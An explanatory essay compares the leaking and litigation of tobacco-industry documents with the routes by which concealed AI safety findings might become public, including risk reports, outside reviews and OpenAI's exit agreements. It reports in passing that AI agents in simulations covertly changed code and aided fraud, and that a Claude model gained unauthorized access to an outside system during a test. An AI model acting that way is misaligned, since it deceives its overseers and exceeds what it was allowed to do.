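# How hidden AI safety findings could become public, compared with the tobacco documents

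## What was hidden, and how to judge a route to disclosure

For about four decades, the large American cigarette manufacturers hid from the public much of what their scientists, lawyers and executives knew about cancer and nicotine. Most of it came out between 1994 and 1998, when an insider leaked documents, one manufacturer broke with the others and settled, the state of Minnesota obtained the companies' files in court, and Congress subpoenaed copies. Each of these is a disclosure route, a way for a hidden finding to leave a company. Stanton Glantz writes in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* that the original leak contained 1,381 documents, and that by May 2025 the archive that grew out of it held more than 24 million documents from tobacco and other industries.

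The same routes matter for artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models; several laws define the term by the computing power used in training (more than 10^26 operations) and by revenue. These companies do much of their own safety testing, so a worrying result may for a time be known only inside the company. If the company wanted to hide it, whether it came out would depend on employees, contracts, courts and legislatures, all of which mattered in the tobacco case. This does not imply that any developer is hiding something now.

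### What the tobacco companies knew

Medical researchers published studies linking smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, but the tobacco companies hid how far their own people accepted the evidence. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science to sow doubt. In April and May 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, visited officials and scientists in the US industry, partly to learn whether they accepted that cigarette smoke causes lung cancer. The visitors reported that everyone they met did, with one exception. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), who were Minnesota's lawyers, conclude in *Decades of Deceit* that most US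 tobacco companies secretly believed it by then. That goes a little further than the visitors' report, which records individuals' opinions rather than any company's official position. In public, the industry took a very different position. At a 1960 trial, *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, it persuaded a jury that a smoker had not proved what caused his cancer, although Reynolds had in its files a 1953 survey in which its own scientist Claude Teague had found that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. The appeals court upheld the verdict, remarking that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable."

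Company insiders were ahead of official science on nicotine. On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo on how the industry should respond to the Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. In the extracts in PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, he states that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. PBS Frontline also reads the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer. That reading is less certain, because Yeaman's list of diseases sets out what the Surgeon General's committee would presumably say, and the next line is "We challenge those charges." Elsewhere in the memo, though, Yeaman put the odds "greatly against" showing that smoke plays no part in cancer.

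The committee had asked the companies for what they knew, but they did not share their knowledge about nicotine. Its 1964 report called smoking a "habituation rather than an addiction." The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* attributes that wording partly to incomplete science and partly to disagreement over what addiction meant, so sharing the memo alone might not have changed it. The companies' denials continued for another thirty years. In 1994, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, Philip Morris told a federal drug advisory committee that addictiveness was largely a matter of opinion. That year the heads of the tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* presents their testimony alongside Yeaman's memo.

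The main events of the disclosure, from Glantz, Ciresi and colleagues and the UCSF Industry Documents Library, ran in this order:

- May 1994: Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, receives leaked Brown & Williamson documents.
- August 1994: Minnesota and a health insurer sue the industry.
- Spring 1997: Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, settles with Minnesota.
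- April 1998: the other companies hand over some 39,000 documents that they had withheld as privileged. Congress obtains them by subpoena and they go online.
- May 1998: the remaining companies settle with Minnesota.
- Later in 1998: 46 state attorneys general sign the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies must publish documents from the state lawsuits.

### What AI developers publish, and what "concealed" means

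A concealed safety finding is a result about a product's dangers that a company knows and keeps from the public, its customers or regulators. At a frontier developer, it could be an unpublished test result, an unreported incident, or an internal estimate of risk that is worse than the public one. Developers also publish a good deal of this kind of material, so the existence of alarming results inside a company does not prove concealment.

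Much of it appears in system cards, documents published with a model that report the tests run on it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, covers the model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automating AI research. It also covers the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what its developers or users intend.

Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports, the first of which appeared in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, requires one every three to six months. Each report must give evidence of what the models can do and how they behave, describe the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also cover certain models that the company uses only internally, and any noteworthy departures from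 practices described in the previous report. Anthropic may redact passages for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but it has promised to disclose the existence of every redaction. The company can change these commitments, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

Some of the results disclosed this way are ones few companies would enjoy publishing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, including an Anthropic researcher, described simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological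 weapons had been off for contractors for eleven months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that much of this was information the company did not have to disclose, and took the report as mildly good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Outside readers cannot check that presumption from the published text.

Silent omission differs from two practices that resemble it. The first is open redaction. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR saw extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers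 therefore know that the evidence exists, who has seen it and why Anthropic withheld it, so they can argue about the decision in public. They also have METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

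Whether an outside review becomes public depends heavily on the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but if it had used the veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

The other case is a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents, reported three on July 30 and missed this one. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the company published it on September 9. Until August, Anthropic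 had the evidence but hadn't noticed the incident, so a whistleblower would have had nothing to report. A plaintiff or regulator with access to the transcripts might in principle have found it first.

A finding counts as concealed when someone in the company knows it, the company keeps it from people outside, and those people have no honest sign that it exists. A delay counts as concealment if it lasts past the product's release and the company tells customers nothing, but an ordinary delay while staff check a result does not.

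### The legal terms

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It does not by itself make the documents public, because a judge can issue a protective order that keeps them confidential. Tobacco companies used such orders for years, which kept one smoker's lawyers from sharing what they had found with lawyers for other smokers.

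Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. The underlying facts remain open to discovery, so a company cannot hide what it knows by telling its lawyers. Work product is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The other side can get the factual part only if it shows that it has a substantial need for it and could not find an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A lawyer's opinions have stronger protection. Ciresi and colleagues stress that the party claiming privilege has to justify the claim. Under the crime-fraud exception, even a valid claim fails if the client used the lawyer's services to commit or hide a crime or fraud.

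These rules mattered to the cigarette makers because plaintiffs could use the companies' own files against them in court. In 1970 David Hardy, one of the industry's outside lawyers, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that proof of a company's actual knowledge would largely establish a plaintiff's case and could also support punitive damages.

A subpoena is a binding order to produce documents or testify. A court, a legislature or an agency can issue one. Congress and agencies can do so without first suing the company.

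A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal a company's non-public information. A nondisparagement agreement forbids an employee to criticize the company, even with true or public facts, so it can silence someone who has no secret to tell. Retaliation is punishing an employee for raising a concern, such as by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay.

### Five questions to ask of any route

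1. Who holds the evidence? A result known to three people is easier to keep than one that circulates. Anthropic's policy requires it to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, which creates many potential witnesses to anything missing from the public version. That helps only with findings that reach the internal report. Copies may also sit with contractors, evaluators or outside lawyers. Yeaman's memo got out through a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson.

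2. What starts the route? An insider can start one alone. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, and a subpoena needs an official with some reason to ask. Smokers could sue because they were ill and published science already pointed at cigarettes. A route that depends on prior suspicion is much weaker where a finding has left no trace outside the company.

3. Who can block it? The company may do so by contract, a judge by protective order, and another company by asserting a privilege of its own. Cost can block a route too. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won its cases by making its opponents spend all their money.

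4. Do documents come out, or only testimony? In 1994 Congress had the heads of the tobacco companies under oath and got denials. Yeaman's memo, written three decades earlier inside one of those companies, was much harder to explain away. Testimony from an insider can tell investigators where to look, but a company can dispute a witness's memory or motives.

5. How long does it take? Minnesota waited about three years and eight months from filing suit to receiving the bulk of the privileged documents. On Anthropic's present schedule, seven to fourteen risk reports would appear in that time, and the model at issue would probably be long out of use. Late disclosure can still support compensation or new law. It does little for people who relied on the product in the meantime.

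### An invented example

The following case is invented. A frontier developer runs 1,000 internal trials of a new model. In 40 of them, the model takes harmful actions that nobody requested. The company marks the report on the trials as privileged and releases the model without disclosing the result.

The rate is 4 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those test conditions, allowing for sampling error, is probably between about 3 and 5.4 percent, so the company could not attribute the result to chance. It could more fairly object that the trials were artificial. Testers often build scenarios to provoke bad behavior, and a rate measured in them does not carry over directly to customers' use. A manager might sincerely believe that the finding did not matter much. This makes the example harder to judge than Yeaman's memo, which contained a plain sentence that any juror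 could understand.

The privilege marking also gives less protection than it appears to, because a label does not make a document privileged. A court would ask whether the company commissioned the report to get legal advice or as a routine part of product testing. The logs of the 1,000 runs would probably count as technical records however the court ruled on the report. But a court considers privilege only after someone has asked for the documents. Smokers with lung cancer knew they were ill and had a product to blame, whereas a customer whose files were damaged by this developer's model might blame an ordinary software fault.

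## How tobacco company insiders got documents out

An employee who has seen a dangerous finding can reveal it even when no customer, court or regulator suspects it exists. Four tobacco insiders did so in the 1990s. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, took copies of a company's papers. The other three, Jeffrey Wigand, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, were scientists whose former employers had bound them to confidentiality, and they mainly gave testimony.

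### The paralegal's copies

In 1988 Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a large Louisville law firm, hired Merrell Williams as a "document analyst" at $9 an hour. The firm was defending Brown & Williamson against lawsuits from smokers, and Williams's job was to read through boxes of the company's records and mark the sensitive ones. Over four years he took copies home, a few memos at a time, in the lining of an overcoat or under an old weight-loss corset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). Security seems to have been weak. His lawyer, J. Fox DeMoisey, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* that the papers had been in a large warehouse, although the company had implied they were in a vault.

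Williams then tried to get an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor to use the documents, but none did. The firm laid him off in 1992, and the next year he had heart surgery, which he blamed on smoking and the stress of the work. In July 1993 DeMoisey told the firm that an unnamed client had copied its documents, would return them, and had a health claim to settle. He demanded $2.5 million.

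The papers could easily have stayed secret at this point. In DeMoisey's account, reported by Weiner (1996) in *the cigarette papers*, the two sides discussed a cash payment in exchange for silence. The company wanted DeMoisey to promise never to represent another smoker. He agreed, but wanted to keep his right to sue the maker of Marlboros, which he smoked. The company turned him down and said that tobacco companies never settled.

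Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs sued Williams in September 1993. A Kentucky judge, Thomas Wine, ordered him to surrender any documents he still had and forbade him to disclose them. An injunction in January 1994 also covered his lawyer, DeMoisey, so Williams could not tell him what the papers contained. Williams challenged the injunction but lost in the state's supreme court because he had missed a 20-day deadline to appeal. Stephens (1995), in *Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs v. Williams*, expressly left open whether a paralegal may use what he learned on the job to sue the firm's client. Wine relaxed the order in November 1995, when the documents were already publicly available on the internet.

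Williams had handed documents back in 1993, but copies survived and went to Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had made a fortune suing over asbestos. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew them to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had just questioned the tobacco executives. The New York Times published its first article on the documents on May 7, 1994. Glantz (1996) recalls in *Stubbing out the truth* that five days later, a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at his university office. The return address was "Mr. Butts," a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*.

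### Why the company could not get them back

Brown & Williamson pursued everyone it could identify as holding copies. It subpoenaed Waxman and another congressman, Ron Wyden, to force them to let its lawyers inspect and copy the documents. Greene (1994), in *Maddox v. Williams*, threw out the subpoenas in June 1994, mainly because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause stops courts from questioning members of Congress about their legislative work. He also called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate. A year later, the appeals court upheld the result in Silberman (1995), *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, even assuming that the papers were both stolen and privileged. It distanced itself from Greene's comments on the company's motives. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that a Virginia court refused to make USA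 Today hand over its copies.

Brown & Williamson took about eight months to find the set of documents in San Francisco. Glantz let reporters and lawyers read the documents but asked them not to name him, so they referred to him as "a professor." The company guessed that the professor was Richard Daynard, who taught law at Northeastern University, and subpoenaed him. Daynard fought the subpoena for months to give Glantz more time. Meanwhile, Glantz had given the documents to his own university's library, because the visitors were a nuisance and his office was tiny. In January 1995, a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer argued in a Mississippi court that the documents were no longer secret, since the public could read them in that library.

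Brown & Williamson's lawyers arrived in early February and demanded the documents back, an end to public access in the meantime, and a list of everyone who had read them. Glantz told Weiner that the demand for their return proved the papers were genuine. The library refused all three demands, and the company sued. It also sent private investigators to watch people going in and out of the reading room.

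In court, Brown & Williamson argued that the documents were stolen property. A court can order the return of a stolen object because the owner no longer has it, but the company still had its originals and had lost only their secrecy. It needed an order to stop the information from spreading. Forbidding publication in advance is known as prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow it under the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked government history of the Vietnam War.

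The library's plans strengthened this argument. Only one person at a time could use the documents in the special collections room, so the librarians decided to scan them for a CD-ROM and the web, which made the university a publisher. Weiner thought the university's defense would have been considerably weaker if the box had stayed in Glantz's office. Christopher Patti, the university's lawyer, said the similarity to the Pentagon Papers became much clearer once actual publication was at issue.

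A temporary order kept the documents from the public from mid-February 1995, and both sides agreed to store them with the campus police. Three rulings then ended the restraint. The dates come from CDC's *University of California San Francisco's Brown & Williamson Collection*, a page by the federal public health agency, and the terms from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995):

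- May 25: the San Francisco Superior Court refuses to return the papers, put them in a receiver's hands or bar publication while the suit continues. It extends the temporary order by 20 days so that the company can appeal.
- June 23: the Court of Appeal refuses to extend the order further.
- June 29: the California Supreme Court also refuses, without comment.

The university opened the documents to readers the next day and began putting them online. In the first five weeks, web users requested more than 52,000 documents.

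These rulings are narrow. The state's highest court declined to extend a temporary order and never ruled on the merits, although Weiner writes that it approved the internet posting. The documents had also been in the newspapers for a year. A company that found a leaked file before anyone had reported on it would have a somewhat better case for an emergency order, at least for a few days.

Brown & Williamson's spokesman said the outcome invited anyone to "steal documents and launder them through the U.C.S.F. library," after which lawyers could call them public. Weiner, who admired the leak, conceded that this was hard to argue with. The company also said that Williams had signed two agreements not to disclose client documents. Its strongest argument was that if Congress had subpoenaed the papers from the company, it could have claimed privilege and a judge could have tested the claim, whereas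 a leak skips that step. Greene answered that a company could hide almost any misconduct if courts let it change the subject to how the evidence got out. His argument is persuasive for papers showing that a company hid a danger to the public, but less so for ordinary legal advice, and a paralegal smuggling out memos can't reliably tell the two apart.

### The journal articles and the book

Glantz and four colleagues wrote five articles about the documents for the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*). The editors used eight reviewers instead of the usual three and accepted all five articles, although the association's lawyers had warned of retaliation. The articles appeared on July 19, 1995, less than three weeks after the documents went online. The first, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), drew on the anonymously leaked documents and also on documents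 from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. The series also described how Brown & Williamson routed damaging research through its lawyers to claim legal privilege.

More than two dozen publishers turned down *The Cigarette Papers* by Weiner's count, and Glantz puts the number above 30. He says that the publishers' lawyers expected to win any libel suit but feared the cost of defending it. At the New Press, ten lawyers in a row said that Brown & Williamson would sue whether or not it had grounds. Some editors told Weiner that legal worries had played no part, and Glantz admits that some found the manuscript dull or too technical. The University of California Press published the book in 1996. *The Cigarette Papers* includes statements by Brown & Williamson and a discussion of the limits of its evidence. By that September, the company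 had not sued anyone over the book.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the withheld interview

Wigand had been Brown & Williamson's head of research, on about $300,000 a year, until the company fired him in 1993. According to PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, he met secretly with David Kessler of the Food and Drug Administration and explained how chemical treatment made nicotine stronger. He also recorded an interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*, despite a confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson.

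In the fall of 1995, CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, ordered the program to drop the story. Her reason, according to the American Journalism Review, was "tortious interference," a rule under which someone who induces another person to break a contract can owe damages to the other party. Wigand's agreement with a tobacco company thus deterred CBS, which had never signed it, even though the company had not threatened to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *'60 Minutes' Strikes a Match but Blows It Out* recounts that the program broadcast a version without the interview that November.

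People at CBS disagreed about how ready the story was. In PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*, Wallace says that they "had the story cold" and that money was the only reason for holding it. But the producer, Lowell Bergman, had planned another month or two of checking. Reason's *Tobacco Row* (1996) adds that CBS had paid Wigand $12,000 as a consultant on an earlier report and had agreed to cover him against libel claims over the interview. Wallace disclosed neither arrangement at the time. They would have helped Brown & Williamson argue that the network had induced Wigand to talk.

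A subpoena offered another way to get Wigand's evidence, because a private contract does not normally excuse a witness from testifying. Cornwell, in *Whistleblower set to put a match to tobacco barons*, describes a legal fight before Wigand answered a subpoena in late November 1995 and gave a deposition (sworn testimony outside a trial) for Mississippi's lawsuit. The judge sealed the deposition, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995), so the public still did not learn what it said. The Wall Street Journal obtained the deposition and published it in January 1996. CBS then ran its interview with Wigand, and the broadcast transcript posted by McSpotlight cites the Journal's publication of the deposition as what had changed.

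Brown & Williamson's side attacked Wigand's honesty. A spokesman for that side predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* that cross-examination would expose him as "a master of deceit." PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR* reports that a public relations consultant for the company helped prepare a dossier of several hundred pages on his alleged misconduct. The Wall Street Journal investigated the accusations and found "scant evidence."

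### DeNoble and Mele

Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine in rats at Philip Morris in the early 1980s. The rats learned to press a lever to get nicotine, which is a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. In 1983 the company had the two men withdraw a paper on this result, which a journal had already accepted, and the following year it closed their laboratory. Confidentiality agreements then kept both men largely silent for a decade.

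The withdrawn paper had left a trace outside the company, however, and Waxman's subcommittee made it public in the spring of 1994. Under pressure from the subcommittee, Philip Morris released both scientists from their agreements, and they testified on April 28. This route involved no theft or breach of contract, but it required someone in authority who already knew whom to ask about, and it required the company's consent. Philip Morris could have refused, but the refusal would have been public, and its chief executive had told the same subcommittee two weeks earlier that nicotine was not addictive.

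### What the papers and the witnesses each contributed

The attacks on Williams did little to discredit his documents. Former co-workers swore that he was "devious and dishonest." Scruggs bought him a house and a 30-foot sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. Brown & Williamson alleged that these were payment for the papers, while Williams, according to KSL, called the money a loan that he was repaying. Although a jury might have distrusted everything he said, the wording of Yeaman's memo didn't depend on his honesty, and the company had the original.

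Wigand had no such protection, because his evidence was largely his own word. But he could answer a regulator's questions about nicotine chemistry in person, whereas the leaked papers, which dated from 1957 to 1991, took a team of specialists months to analyze. The rat studies fall somewhere in between, since DeNoble and Mele could describe an experiment and point to a manuscript written before anyone had a reason to embellish it.

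Speaking out hurt all of them, though Williams also gained $1.5 million, which Scruggs paid. Williams spent two years under a court order that kept him from discussing the papers freely with his lawyer, and Brown & Williamson tried to have him held in criminal contempt, which carried six months in prison. He told a Louisville newspaper that the pressure contributed to his divorce. Prosecutors never charged him, and the company eventually dropped its suit. Wigand faced the industry's lawsuits until a settlement agreement freed him in June 1997. DeNoble and Mele lost their jobs and, for years, the right to publish their work. Glantz, who had only received a box of documents, had to fight off an attempt in Congress to cancel his research grant.

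### The five questions, and files that record their readers

The most productive leak came from Williams, a junior employee of an outside firm. At an AI developer, people in a similar position would include contractors who review test transcripts and staff who assemble records for lawyers or evaluators. They may see more raw evidence than a senior manager does, and they have less to lose in salary and stock. One of them could start a leak alone, as Williams did. He also needed someone willing to take the papers, and his first three attempts failed. A leaker today could post the documents online, but would still need an expert like Glantz to explain them, because most readers would understand little of a folder of test logs.

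The Kentucky court orders bound Williams and his lawyer, but not Congress or the library once they had copies. Orders covering an AI developer's ordinary internal reports would probably have the same limit. Courts might treat a report on whether a model can help build a biological weapon differently, because they have been more willing to consider blocking publication that would directly endanger lives or national security. A leaker could remove the hazardous details, but the company could then say the published version was misleading.

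The route was also slow. The first newspaper article appeared six years after Williams started at the firm, when Yeaman's memo was almost 31 years old. Wigand appeared on CBS nearly three years after he was dismissed. For DeNoble and Mele the delay was ten years. Much of the delay came from the search for a recipient and from fear of lawsuits, and web publishing shortens only the search.

Williams also had the advantage of working with paper documents, which left no record of who had read them. In 1994 Brown & Williamson told the Silberman court that the company needed to see Congress's copies, partly to learn exactly which documents he had taken. A company with access logs, which record who opened, copied or printed each file and when, could look that up. Software that flags or blocks bulk downloads might stop the copying early, and even slow, careful copying over four years would be recorded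 in the logs throughout.

Access logs are much less useful against someone who takes a single document that their job requires them to read. If 200 employees have opened a risk report, the log will list 200 names but won't show who photographed the screen. The company can narrow the list by giving each reader a slightly different copy. An insider who suspects this may describe the finding without releasing the file, which leaves the public no document to check the testimony against. Even a released file may be doubted, because anyone can fabricate a digital file. Brown & Williamson authenticated its papers by demanding them back, but a developer that stays silent gives no such confirmation. The logs are also evidence of which managers opened a finding and when, and a plaintiff who knew to ask could seek them in discovery.

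## Contracts that stop AI employees from speaking

Most AI employees who know of a worrying result will never copy a file. They could still describe it to a reporter or a regulator, but contracts limit that too. Employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join and may sign further agreements when they leave. The best-documented example is the exit paperwork OpenAI used until May 2024.

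### OpenAI's exit papers

Employees leaving OpenAI received an exit letter and a contract called a "General Release." Under the 2024 version of the letter (OpenAI, 2024), anyone with vested units had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. Units were OpenAI's form of equity, and they vested once an employee had worked long enough to earn them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay, but OpenAI only let employees who signed keep the units that had already vested.

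The release also went well beyond a promise not to sue. The leaver agreed:

- not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date;
- to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family;
- to keep OpenAI's proprietary information confidential and hand back all documents;
- to give up existing legal claims, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed;
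- to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of in court.

Anyone who broke the promises about secrecy or criticism could owe damages and legal fees, and OpenAI could take back their equity. The letter suggested that departing employees had 60 days, but the release became void if they did not sign within seven, so they had much less time to find a lawyer. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative refused.

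Another departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent documents with a different threat, to bar anyone who did not sign from future tender offers. Private companies organize these sales so that staff can turn their equity into cash, and OpenAI employees had few other ways to do so. OpenAI could therefore make the units nearly worthless to their holder without canceling them.

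According to the first news report on the agreement, which the blogger Willison quotes, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. The agreement's wording is slightly narrower, since it covers the "terms" of the release, but a former employee who mentioned having promised not to criticize OpenAI would still have revealed a term. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

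### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, which would leave them about $350,000 or less without it.

If he had signed and stayed silent, he would have kept the $2 million in units. If he had signed and criticized the company anyway, he would have risked losing the units and owing damages and OpenAI's legal fees. Refusing to sign put only the units at risk, so it was the better choice for someone who expected to speak. Still, if he had thought there was a one-in-four chance that OpenAI would cancel the units, his expected loss would have been $500,000, more than everything else his family owned.

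Refusing let him keep the right to criticize OpenAI. But the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so he could not freely publish what he had learned there. He wrote at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

The sums have grown since then. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, the average employee would build up a stake the size of Kokotajlo's in about 16 months.

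### How the terms became public, and what OpenAI released

Vox reported the terms on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the next day. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

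Vox then published leaked company papers that, as Gizmodo reported, senior executives including Altman had signed. Kwon signed the exit letter, and Altman signed the 2023 founding documents of the company that held the employees' equity. Those documents allowed that company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and to decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman's signature proves that he approved them, though a chief executive may sign a long contract without reading every clause. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked at its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew.

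On May 23, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also dropped the nondisparagement term from its exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Former employees who were senior enough to negotiate their own terms seem most likely to have one, and they may also know the most.

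The release left the duty of confidentiality in place, and OpenAI's message did not restore legal claims that former employees had given up. The company said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others in tender offers and that it did not expect this to change, which was a weaker commitment than its promise about cancellation.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

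In the summer of 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates their follow-up letter to July 1. Their lawyers cited SEC Rule 21F-17(a), among other laws, according to Whistleblower Network News. The rule forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

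A company can break the rule through the wording of a contract alone. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with its clients. In 2015 the SEC penalized the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct it, so OpenAI's change of policy in May 2024 was not a complete defense.

The whistleblowers' four main allegations were that OpenAI's agreements had no exemption for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities, were themselves secret, and made employees give up the money that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. The leaked 2024 release expressly allowed departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency, so the first two allegations must rest mainly on other contracts or earlier versions. The release gives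 more support to the fourth, because it made employees waive "any monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. OpenAI could have argued that an SEC award is different because the agency pays it, but a departing employee reading the clause without a lawyer would probably not have made that distinction.

Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on August 1 asking for the new contract wording, the number of employees who had asked permission to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements. A penalty would have had a limited effect on safety disclosures, because the rule protects reports about securities violations. An employee worried about a dangerous model would have to explain how the company had misled investors about it.

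### What other developers have used

Anthropic also used nondisparagement terms, but put much less financial pressure on employees to accept them than OpenAI did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said in 2024 that the company had included the terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, had been removing them since June 1 of that year, and had never tied them to vested equity. An employee who refused them would typically have lost severance pay, perhaps a few weeks' or months' salary.

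McCandlish also said that some agreements had been "unclear" on whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying it had offered such agreements, and that everyone was now free to disclose that they had signed one. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce old terms against people raising safety concerns, but said it would continue to honor mutual agreements.

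Much less is public about contracts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Current and former DeepMind staff were among the signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which objected to broad confidentiality agreements, so DeepMind employees evidently felt bound by similar ones.

Developers also have policies on how staff can raise concerns, and for a long time most kept them private. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group founded in Berlin, compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepMind and the French developer Mistral. As of August 2025, only OpenAI had published its policy and reporting system in full, and none of the six disclosed the outcomes of reports. When the initiative asked companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

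xAI said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a whistleblowing policy but did not publish it. For Google, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to the company's general code of conduct. Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* appeared. An Anthropic employee had already described part of the system in 2024. Staff could report breaches of the company's safety policy anonymously on an outside platform, and the reports went to the executive responsible for that policy, or to the board if the reporter did not trust him. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, was then the board member who handled reports to the board, and other commenters asked for someone more independent.

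Under its current policy, OpenAI prohibits retaliation and runs a 24-hour anonymous line (OpenAI, 2026). The policy recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies and names four, including the SEC and the California attorney general's office. Some internal reports may go to the board's audit committee. But current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

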